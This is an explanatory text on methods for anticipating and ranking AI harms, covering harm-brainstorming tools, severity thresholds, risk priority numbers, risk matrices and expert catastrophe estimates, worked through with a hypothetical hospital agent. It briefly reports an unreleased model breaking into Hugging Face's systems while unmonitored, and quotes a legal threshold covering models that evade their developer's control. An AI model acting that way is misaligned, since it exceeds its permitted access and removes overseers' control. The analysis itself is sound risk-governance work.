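Teams can draw on records of past harms as well as their imagination. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harms involving AI, some of which would have sounded far-fetched before they happened. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) begins with a British example. In August 2020, the government used an algorithm to predict the grades of students whose A-level exams it had cancelled because of Covid-19. About 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, poorer students did disproportionately badly, and the government withdrew the results after protests. Anyone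 who worries about a system that grades or ranks people can now cite this case to show colleagues that the worry isn't just speculation.

Searching such a database takes time and some idea of what to look for. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that automates this search for developers who build AI applications by writing prompts, the instructions that tell a language model what to do. The tool compares a prompt with articles in the database and displays the closest matches. Ten Google employees who rated fifteen design ideas for the tool were lukewarm about this feature, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 5. A feed of the latest incidents came last with 2.4, while having a model suggest ways people might use the application scored 4.1.

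A database of news reports has a more basic limit. For a harm to get in, it must happen, somebody must notice it and connect it to the AI system, and a journalist must find out. The hospital's five failures would fare very differently:

| Failure | Who would notice | Likely to become a news report? |
|---|---|---|
| A: missed emergency | The family, who may blame a slow hospital and never learn that an agent sorted the message | Sometimes |
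| B: worse answers in a second language | Probably nobody, since each patient sees only their own answer | Only if someone compares the groups |
| C: one patient's record shown to another | The patient who receives it | Yes |
| D: theft of the database | The hospital, or people who find their records for sale | Yes |
| E: nurses stop reading messages | Perhaps the nurses themselves | Not until it contributes to A |

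A team that took its list from the database would think of C and D at once but could easily miss B, which may be the worst of the five. The database also has the fewest reports on new kinds of system. Nobody could have reported the theft of records through an agent's export tool before agents had such tools, so finding no reports of a failure is poor evidence that it is unlikely.

The record's coverage of harms like B can improve, but only after somebody has counted them. If one hospital compares its error rates by language and publishes the result, every other hospital can look it up.

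### Having a language model write the harms

AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", was an early attempt to use a language model to help imagine harms. Like FMEA, it works through a system in a fixed order, but it goes through the people affected instead of the parts. Buçinca and colleagues gave a short description of a system to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and had the model suggest whom the system might affect, including people who never use it. These people became the rows of a grid. The columns were ways the system could go wrong, such as raising a false alarm or missing a case, once or repeatedly.

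Each cell of the grid contains an unfinished story. For the hospital agent, one might read, "You are the daughter of a patient. The agent files your message about his chest pain as routine. You may be harmed because..." The researchers had both GPT-3 and paid online workers complete the stories. The daughter has a good chance of getting her own row in this grid, because the example list the researchers gave the model included family and friends.

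They tried this on five imagined systems, for hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring staff messages and diagnosing disease, and collected 4,113 completions. They judged only 7% of these meaningless or not really harms. For the diagnosis system, the workers produced an average of 8.2 kinds of harm per affected group and GPT-3 produced 7.7, while the two sets combined averaged 11.0. Pooling two lists can't reduce the variety, so the last figure is less impressive than it looks, and a fairer comparison would set the pooled list against one of the same length from a single source. Still, the two sources tended towards different harms. The workers wrote more often about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotyping, and GPT-3 wrote more often about poor service and lost opportunities.

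The most interesting result for worst-case thinking is that specifying in a story that the system had made an egregious error made no significant difference to the mix of harms for any of the five systems. The researchers suggest that the change in wording may have been too slight. Naming a type of harm did make a difference; for instance, a story that mentioned financial strain drew out more harms to do with money and jobs. So the hospital team might get little from telling a model to assume the agent has failed badly, and more from asking what happens to patients who write in their second language.

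The researchers showed the 4,113 examples to nine professionals with experience of responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company, but nobody rated the examples for likelihood or severity. All nine pointed out sensible harms that they thought they would have missed. Several worried, however, that the tool replaced the work of thinking up harms with reading them, and the volume of examples supports this concern. The five systems produced an average of 823 examples each, so a reviewer who spent a minute on each example would need almost 14 hours for a single system.

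One of the nine wanted the tool to show how severe each harm was. Another asked who would assign the scores and whose values they would reflect. The researchers think online workers could rate severity, but they advise caution about automating the choice of which harms to address first.

AHA! also looks only at what happens when a system misbehaves, though Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that harms can come from malicious use and from a system doing exactly what its owners intended. At the hospital, this focus would leave out an attack like D and probably E.

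### Whether the extra harms are the serious ones

Farsight goes further than AHA! because its creators tested whether people got better at imagining harms themselves. Of the ten Google employees in the design study, six had no expertise in responsible AI, and none of those six usually thought about harms when writing a prompt. Farsight appears next to the prompt as the developer types. Besides finding news reports, it uses a language model to suggest uses of the application, the people affected and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit these suggestions or add to them.

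Wang and colleagues recruited 42 people who build applications with prompts. Participants first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then worked on a detector of toxic text using Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite or a written guide, with 14 people assigned to each. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Farsight users listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the final task than in the first, and Farsight Lite users listed 3.00 more. Both increases were statistically significant. People who had used the written guide did no better than before.

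Seven people then rated the study's 989 harms, three to each harm. They didn't know which tool was linked to each harm, although four of them had co-written the paper. None of the tools significantly changed the average likelihood or severity of the harms that participants listed unaided.

The ratings don't establish that the extra harms were as serious as the others, because the raters hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings that noisy, Farsight could have made people somewhat better or worse at spotting severe harms without the averages showing it. Wang and colleagues regard it as a limitation that the raters were specialists in responsible AI, not experts in the applications' subject matter or people whom the harms might affect.

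Even if the averages are right, a longer list has some value. If one in five of the harms a person thinks of is severe, someone who lists eight harms instead of five will have 1.6 severe ones on average instead of 1, and a better chance of having included the worst. But they will also have more harms to sort through, and the proportion worth testing will be the same.

The change in how participants approached the task was more encouraging. Before using any tool, most started with how the application could malfunction, much as in FMEA. Afterwards, more started with who would use it and for what. Farsight's users in particular began to consider people affected indirectly, and harms that occur even when the application works, such as students using a summariser to cheat. People who think this way seem more likely to notice failure E. However, participants did the final task in the same session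 as they used the tool, so nobody knows how long the habit lasts.

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3, and a current one would probably write fewer meaningless descriptions of harms and more good ones. If anything, that would make the descriptions harder to review. A better model also wouldn't settle the disagreement over severity, because it was human raters who disagreed.

### Dull harms among the nightmares

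Blackman wants executives to lose sleep over their nightmares, and the weather service's crystal ball shows a failure so bad that team members have stopped speaking to one another. Strong feelings get people to act, but they may also determine which harms people attend to. If everyone at the hospital voted for the two or three items that alarmed them most, the stolen database and the overnight death would get many votes, while the harm to second-language patients might get only the receptionist's.

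The experiments don't show whether this happens. Most of the premortem studies measured confidence or counted reasons. Gallop and Bischoff's panel did assess the risks themselves, but a risk had to score well for creativity to be rated good, which counts against harms that are serious and common but already familiar. AHA! offers slight evidence against the effect, since stories about egregious errors did not displace more ordinary kinds of harm. But those were separate stories, and their writers didn't have to choose which harms to put first.

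Blackman's own example suggests a partial remedy. Women over 40 missing out on interviews is a slow, statistical harm with no single dramatic event, and he turns it into a nightmare by describing the moment when the company finds out. The hospital could describe B in the same way: "We discover that, over the past year, the agent gave 1,460 extra bad answers to patients writing in a second language, and that 15 of them came to serious harm." The team can then take B as seriously as a death from a missed message. E has no victims to count yet, but the team can still write "We discover that no nurse has opened a routine message since June", which the hospital can check in its access logs the same afternoon.

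## Scoring severity and likelihood

The hospital team can now describe failure B, the worse service for patients who write in a second language, vividly enough for colleagues to take it seriously. It still has to compare B with a stolen database and an overnight death. In most scoring methods, a team rates how bad each harm would be and how likely it is, combines the ratings, and starts at the top of the resulting list. But how the team combines its ratings can reverse the list, even if no one changes their mind about any failure.

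### Scale, scope and irremediability

In its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the United Nations tells companies to judge the severity of their effects on people by "scale, scope and irremediable character". *Scale* is how grave the harm is for a person who suffers it, *scope* is how many people suffer it, and *irremediability* is the degree to which nobody can undo it or make it good. Likelihood is not part of the definition. For the hospital's five failures, the team might write:

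| Failure | Scale | Scope | Can anyone put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: missed emergency | Death | One patient at a time | No |
| B: worse answers in a second language | Mostly a second message or a missed appointment, sometimes serious illness | Everyone who writes in a second language, with about 15 people a year seriously harmed | Usually, if somebody notices soon enough |
| C: one patient's record shown to another | Loss of medical privacy | One patient at a time | Hardly, since the other patient has read it |
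| D: theft of the database | Loss of medical privacy, perhaps blackmail | Up to 400,000 patients | No |
| E: nurses stop reading messages | Whatever the nurses then miss | Any patient whose message the agent misfiles | The nurses can start reading again, but too late for some patients |

A is the worst for any one person, and D affects the most people. The Guiding Principles give no rule for weighing one against the other, so the team has to decide how many stolen records are as bad as a death. The United Nations treats severity as relative to the other harms a company has identified, so even the maker of a calendar app has a most severe harm. It also means that a team can't rank B if it never identified B.

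Two of the other instructions help the team rank B. Companies should pay special attention to groups at heightened risk of vulnerability or marginalisation, and they can include this work in their ordinary risk management only if it covers more than risks to the company itself. The team therefore can't rank B low just because it poses little risk to the hospital.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

A relative scale is not much use to a legislator, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. California put numbers into SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. These are the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and more than $1 billion in damage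 to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

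The definition excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere, and lawful activity by the federal government.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which models need special safeguards, sets a much higher threshold than California's. It defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least 40 times California's number of people and at least 200 times its sum of money. Dividing the money by the number of people gives $20 million per casualty for California and roughly $100 million for OpenAI, though presumably neither threshold was meant to put a price on casualties.

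OpenAI's numbers may change, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). One unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and a second, Astra, seemed close to the framework's critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the critical level in *Path to Astra*.

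None of the hospital's failures comes near either threshold. The theft of 400,000 records would reach California's $1 billion threshold only if each stolen record led to $2,500 of property loss, and medical privacy may not count as property. B would fall outside the law even if it harmed enough people. If four hospitals used the same agent with the same results, about 60 people a year would come to serious harm, which exceeds the threshold of 50. But they would be harmed one at a time, over a year, by wrong or incomplete answers, so there would be no single incident for the law to apply to, even if 400 hospitals used the agent and 6,000 people were harmed.

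OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't mention a single incident, so 6,000 grave injuries a year could meet it. They would still fall outside the framework's main work, because OpenAI closely tracks only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. (How it chose them is a matter for the later discussion of dividing audit effort.)

Persuasion, which used to be on OpenAI's list as well, is a harm that might never produce an incident. A model that slightly shifts the opinions of ten million people could matter a great deal even if no one could name a victim. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on terms of service that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models. The blogger thezvi,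 in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive" and replied that the need for a wider response from society did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

High thresholds can still be reasonable. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. They also set a lower bar for reporting, so a developer that loses control of a model must tell the state within 15 days if even one person is injured as a result. A threshold can sensibly mark where a special duty begins, but the hospital can't use it to decide what to test first, because all five failures are on the same side of it.

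### Likelihood, and how sure anyone is of it

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses risk science's definition of risk, which combines the severity of an activity's consequences with uncertainty about them. The paper examines how researchers measure the fairness of AI hiring tools. Only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and in 75% of cases researchers reported their results without estimating how much they might vary.

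An average score can hide how often a tool fails. By a convention in American employment law, a hiring process is suspect if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose two hiring tools both average 85% on this measure, but one stays close to its average while the other varies widely from one batch of applicants to the next. The second tool will fall below 80% far more often.

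Wilson and colleagues suggest giving a range where knowledge is limited. An evaluator might put the chance that a model produces false information between 25% and 50%, rather than at 40%. This means it is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than getting heads in one toss. The evaluator should also say whether the knowledge behind the range is strong, moderate or weak.

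A confident low estimate can lead people to leave safeguards switched off. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### The risk priority number

FMEA, the part-by-part method that the team tried earlier, turns these judgements into a *risk priority number* by multiplying scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and difficulty of detection. The hospital team settles on these scores:

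| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: worse answers in a second language | 5 | 8 | 9 | 360 |
| E: nurses stop reading messages | 6 | 6 | 9 | 324 |
| C: one patient's record shown to another | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| A: missed emergency | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
| D: theft of the database | 10 | 1 | 8 | 80 |

The order is B, E, C, A, D, the reverse of the order by severity. A team that followed the number would spend its first week on the failure it considers least severe and might never get to the theft of every patient's record.

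Ranking B first may be right, since it seriously harms about 15 people a year. But if so, the multiplication produced the right ranking by luck, because B's severity score of 5 describes one typical bad answer, not the year's total harm.

The scores are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody on the team established that it was twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. The team could just as well decide that each step up the severity scale doubles the harm, so that a 5 stands for 16 units, a 6 for 32, and so on up to 512 for a 10. This would keep every severity judgement in the same order. Multiplying by the same occurrence and detection scores would then give 4,608 for A, 4,096 for D, 1,728 for E, 1,536 for C and 1,152 for B, which moves B from first to last.

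Multiplication does mean something when the quantities have units. Earlier, the team put the chance of losing the whole database within five years at 1 in 5,000. Multiplying that by 400,000 records gives an *expected loss* of 80 records, the average over many imagined hospitals in the same position. The 1 in 5,000 may be a poor guess, but the result is still a number of records. A score of 80 from 10 × 1 × 8 has no unit. A fault that hardly matters (severity 1), happens often (8) and is almost impossible to notice (10) also scores 80.

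The product also changes most, proportionally, for the failures the team knows least about. Raising D's occurrence score from 1 to 2 doubles its number to 160, while raising B's from 8 to 9 adds only an eighth. Nobody has yet attacked the hospital agent in this way, so a reasonable occurrence score for D might be anywhere from 1 to 3, giving a risk priority number between 80 and 240. At 240, D would rank above both A and C.

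The rows are not independent either. A's detection score of 6 assumes that nurses still read most messages. If E has already happened, that score should be nearer 10, and a score of 10 would raise A from 162 to 270.

Even the direction of a scale can change which failure comes first. The hospital team gives a 10 to the failures that are hardest to detect, so hidden failures move up the list. Rismani and colleagues describe the detection score the other way round, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected, but still treat a higher product as a higher risk. If the hospital team reversed its detection scores to match and then multiplied, C would come first with 140 and B would drop to 80, largely because B is so hard to detect.

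Agreement within the team doesn't fix these problems. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) argue in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that nobody should use a measurement that fails to capture what it is supposed to, however reliable it is. The hospital could calculate the same score of 360 every month for a year and still not know what the score measures.

### Risk matrices

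Many organisations skip the multiplication and use a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour. The matrix looks more modest than a risk priority number because it doesn't separate a score of 162 from one of 168.

The best-known criticism of risk matrices, which the risk analyst Tony Cox set out in his 2008 paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, is that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one even when people know the true probabilities and losses. The smallest possible matrix has two scales, probability and loss, each running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5. A risk is low if it is below 0.5 on both scales, high if it is above 0.5 on both, and medium otherwise. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a loss of 0.49 is therefore low, while one with a probability of 0.51 and a loss of 0.02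 is medium. The matrix ranks the second risk higher, even though the first has an expected loss of 0.24 and the second only 0.01, a difference of a factor of about 24.

A finer grid shrinks such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The rest tend to share a rating or fall in cells whose ranges overlap.

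His most damaging point concerns hazards that are less likely the more severe they are. Suppose that each risk's probability and loss add up to 0.75. Risks in the middle of the range are rated low, such as one with a probability of 0.375 and a loss of 0.375, which has an expected loss of 0.14. Risks at either end are rated medium, such as one with a probability of 0.65 and a loss of 0.10, which has an expected loss of 0.065. Every medium risk here has a smaller expected loss than every low risk, so a team would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

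The hospital's failures rank in opposite orders by severity (D, A, C, E, B) and by occurrence (B, E, C, A, D). This pattern is probably not peculiar to an invented example, since organisations tend to have already dealt with anything that was both frequent and terrible. If the team splits both of its ten-point scales between 5 and 6, only E rates as high, because it scores a 6 on each. The other four, which range from a daily wrong answer to the loss of 400,000 records, all rate as medium. If the team lowers the severity cutoff by one point, B also becomes high.

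Cox compares risks by expected loss, which someone who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight might not accept as the right measure. But the matrix doesn't consistently give catastrophes extra weight either, so this objection doesn't justify using it.

People who use matrices usually defend them on other grounds, saying that filling in the grid makes a team state and discuss its judgements. Without it, the hospital's lawyer and receptionist could finish the meeting without learning how much they disagree about B. The severity ratings in the Farsight study showed that even specialists may disagree that much.

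This is a good reason to have the conversation, but it only weakly supports using the cells as a to-do list. The team would get the same benefit by writing down each person's severity and likelihood estimates, with reasons, and keeping the two in separate columns. It should probably also write likelihoods as frequencies, because "four times a day" is much easier to dispute than "8".

### Ranking from order alone

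One way to avoid treating ranks as quantities is to work only with the ranks. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to do this for AI harms in general. They argue that annotators may reliably agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, but would probably disagree about how much worse.

The data come from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. In March and April 2024, invited experts made 816 annotations recording the kind of harm in each incident and who suffered it. The researchers sorted the annotations into nine categories of harm and nine groups of people or organisations. They then ranked the groups by severity, from artists and content creators at the bottom, through business, workers, users and vulnerable groups, to government and the general public at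 the top.

For each category, they calculated an index between 0 and 1 that is higher when more of the harm falls on groups near the top of the order. They derived it from the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. With nine groups, it simplifies to the average rank of those harmed minus 0.5, all divided by 9. If half of a category's annotations concern users (rank 6) and half concern vulnerable groups (rank 7), the average rank is 6.5 and the index is 0.67.

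Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Autonomy harms (0.53) and financial and business harms (0.51) scored lowest. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention.

That conclusion relies heavily on the index, which in this analysis scores severity by who is harmed, regardless of how badly. An artist's death would therefore count for less than a nuisance to the general public. The index would be useless for the hospital because patients are the victims in all five failures. If the team classed them all as "users", a fatal delay and a garbled answer would have the same severity.

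The researchers describe their order of groups as illustrative, and it has a large effect on the scores. They calculated the lowest and highest scores that any order could produce. Political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, so the published 0.85 is almost the highest possible score for that category. Financial and business harms ranged only from 0.35 to 0.67.

They also tested how stable the ranking was. Making up to five random swaps between neighbours in the order barely changed the ranking, with rank correlations of 0.97 or more. Randomly deleting 80% of the annotations left the same categories at the top and bottom. These are useful checks against noise, but people who disagree about severity may disagree by more than a few neighbouring places. Somebody who thinks harm to vulnerable groups is the worst kind and harm to governments is among the mildest would need a quite different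 order.

The index still has part of the problem with multiplying ranks, because averaging ranks treats every step between neighbouring groups as equal. A category that harms only users gets 0.61, and so does one that harms workers and vulnerable groups equally often, since the average rank is 6 in both cases. Whether the two are equally bad depends on the size of the gaps between groups, which the researchers wanted to avoid assuming.

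The framework can also take severity ranks for the incidents themselves, so that a death counts for more than an inconvenience, regardless of who suffers it. That seems a better use, although Vei and colleagues cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident's severity differently. The framework would suit a regulator with hundreds of incidents to summarise. The hospital team has already ranked its five failures by severity, so it would learn nothing new from an average.

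## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened

Nobody has ever stolen the hospital's patient database, but the team estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing all of it within five years. A team can make such an estimate by counting past incidents, multiplying the chances of the steps in a scenario, or asking experts. Counting is enough for failure B, the worse answers to patients who write in a second language, because the agent makes four extra mistakes a day. The team can learn much less about the theft by counting, and almost nothing about an AI catastrophe that kills a million people.

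### Counting past incidents

A clean record rules out less than people tend to think. Suppose the agent has run for six months without a theft. Even if thefts happened six times a year on average, a hospital would have about a 1 in 20 chance of going six months without one. By the same standard, ten clean years would only rule out an average rate above three thefts a decade.

A record of past harms also has to cover the system people are worried about. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers estimating the chance of human extinction from the number of people AI has killed so far. There have been too few deaths to establish a trend. If a trend did emerge, it would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction from current AI, but the worry is about later systems.

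People can sometimes estimate the chance of a disaster they have never seen. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a large asteroid hitting the Earth. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody knows of a similar relationship for AI. The hospital could record a thousand garbled appointment times without learning anything about the chance that someone will steal its database.

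### Multiplying the steps

The team calculated its 1 in 5,000 from one branch of an event tree, multiplying a 1 in 50 chance of a successful manipulation by a 1 in 100 chance that the network's block on large transfers is down. Showing both figures gives colleagues two specific guesses to dispute. But the calculation assumes that the two events are independent, and an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also know to wait for a night when the block is off for maintenance. If the block is down in 1 in 10 successful attacks, the combined chance is 1 in 500. That is above the team's cut-off of 1 in 1,000, so the theft of the whole database would go back on the list of scenarios to plan for.

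Many published estimates of AI risk don't multiply separate factors together. Touzet and colleagues point out that most of them measure only what a model can do. A risk estimate also needs to cover who would misuse the model, against whom, and how the harm would come about.

Wide uncertainty about each step can also push the average risk well above the typical one. Suppose the team can only say that each of its two chances is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The nine combinations average about 1 in 730, which is higher than eight of the nine. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead in such cases, and calculates a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. A team that wants to compare expected losses still needs the average, even though it describes the typical combination poorly, because the single worst combination contributes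 about four-fifths of the total risk.

### What 272 experts estimated

For most AI catastrophes, the only available estimates come from expert judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The researchers, most of them at MIT, ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

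To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The researchers emailed invitations to 826 people from their own database and from participants' nominations of colleagues, and 163 (20%) took part. The rest of the panel, apparently about 110 people, came through professional networks and a sign-up form open to anyone, and the researchers could not calculate a response rate for them. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies, and 79% of those who gave a region lived in Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts.

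The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to environmental harm. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The researchers gave them examples of each level in ten areas of harm:

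- physical harm
- damage to infrastructure
- damage to property
- financial loss
- environmental damage
- toxic or malicious content
- differential treatment of groups
- human and civil rights
- democratic norms
- privacy

The experts did this for the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. In *business as usual*, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

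Under business as usual, the average chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the figures for the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
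| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group, of 34 experts.

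The order of the top five means very little, because their average severity scores range only from 3.49 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. The order also changed when the researchers asked everyone to pick the three risks that most concerned them. Overreliance on AI, the category that includes failure E, came eighth by that measure and 20th by average severity.

The confidence intervals show how uncertain the averages are, but they give little information about how far the experts disagreed. An average of 20% could mean that every expert answered 20%, or that one in five answered 100% and the rest answered 0%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, and disagreed more about risks with no past cases to judge from, such as misaligned AI and power centralisation.

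The answer format may also have pushed the figures up. An expert with no idea might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The two highest averages, 21.5% and 21.0%, are close to that. An expert who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 would have had to assign a hundredth of a point. The same experts might well have given lower figures if the researchers had asked directly for the odds of a catastrophe, though this doesn't show that the panel was guessing.

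### A million deaths or $100 billion

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of the ten areas. Examples include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, a global loss of privacy, and the collapse of democracy worldwide. The first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000, far below the $20 million per casualty in California's threshold or the roughly $100 million in OpenAI's.

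Losses of $100 billion from AI by 2030 are much easier to imagine than a million deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. One expert wrote that bias in AI systems for recruitment, insurance and loans was sure to cost more than $2 billion a year, and that the cost would be hard to keep below $20 billion even with pragmatic measures. At $20 billion a year, losses would reach $100 billion in five years, so an expert who added them up this way could count ordinary unfairness in lending and hiring as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

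Saeri and colleagues accept that their examples may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Without a separate figure for each area of harm, readers can't tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to deaths. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths.

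MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, states that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper supports a similar claim with guidelines on dam safety. A dam engineer can calculate the chance of failure from the dam's condition and flood records, whereas the 10% here is an average of expert opinions about very different outcomes. The paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. The experts' answers are a reason to take these risks seriously, but they can't show that AI exceeds a safety limit set for dams.

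### Eighteen risks of 10%

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe by 2030, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Using the published averages for the five risks in the table, and 10% for the other 13, raises this to 91%.

Dependence between the risks can greatly change the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the world manages AI badly, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that otherwise none of them does. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%. The average number of catastrophes is 1.8 in both calculations, but with dependence they all occur if AI is managed badly, when there are nine on average.

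Some of the study's categories unavoidably depend on one another. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the event could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Two other categories, competitive dynamics and governance failure, mostly describe conditions that make other disasters more likely.

We don't know whether the experts would accept the 85%, because the researchers didn't ask them about the risks jointly. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high probability of at least one catastrophe, since the outcomes are likely to be correlated. That is fair, but however correlated the outcomes are, anyone who gives dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of ending in catastrophe must put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or more. Perhaps nobody on the panel believes all 18 figures, since each expert rated only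 some of the risks. Asking each expert for the chance of any AI catastrophe would have been a useful check, because an expert who answered 5% after giving 20% for one risk would have had to revise one of those estimates.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement. Nothing similar has happened before, there is no reliable theory of how AI and society will develop, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously.

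Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero.

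Narayanan and Kapoor show that trusting the forecaster with the better record fails for rare events, because someone can have an excellent record on everything else and still greatly exaggerate the chance of a rare disaster. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. The second would put the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Even so, under a common scoring rule, an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster score better.

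Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, but their point seems right and also applies to much of the MIT study. Researchers can partly check an estimate for fraud or cybercrime against past losses, but they have no comparable record for misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they object to governments using them to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They are not against thinking ahead, and said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they would spend more of their time on the medium-term future of AI.

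Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy. Hickman argues, in part, that numerical forecasts make people accountable because others can see who has been right about AI progress. That works for questions answered within a few years, but the example of the two forecasters shows that we can't use it to identify who is right about extinction.

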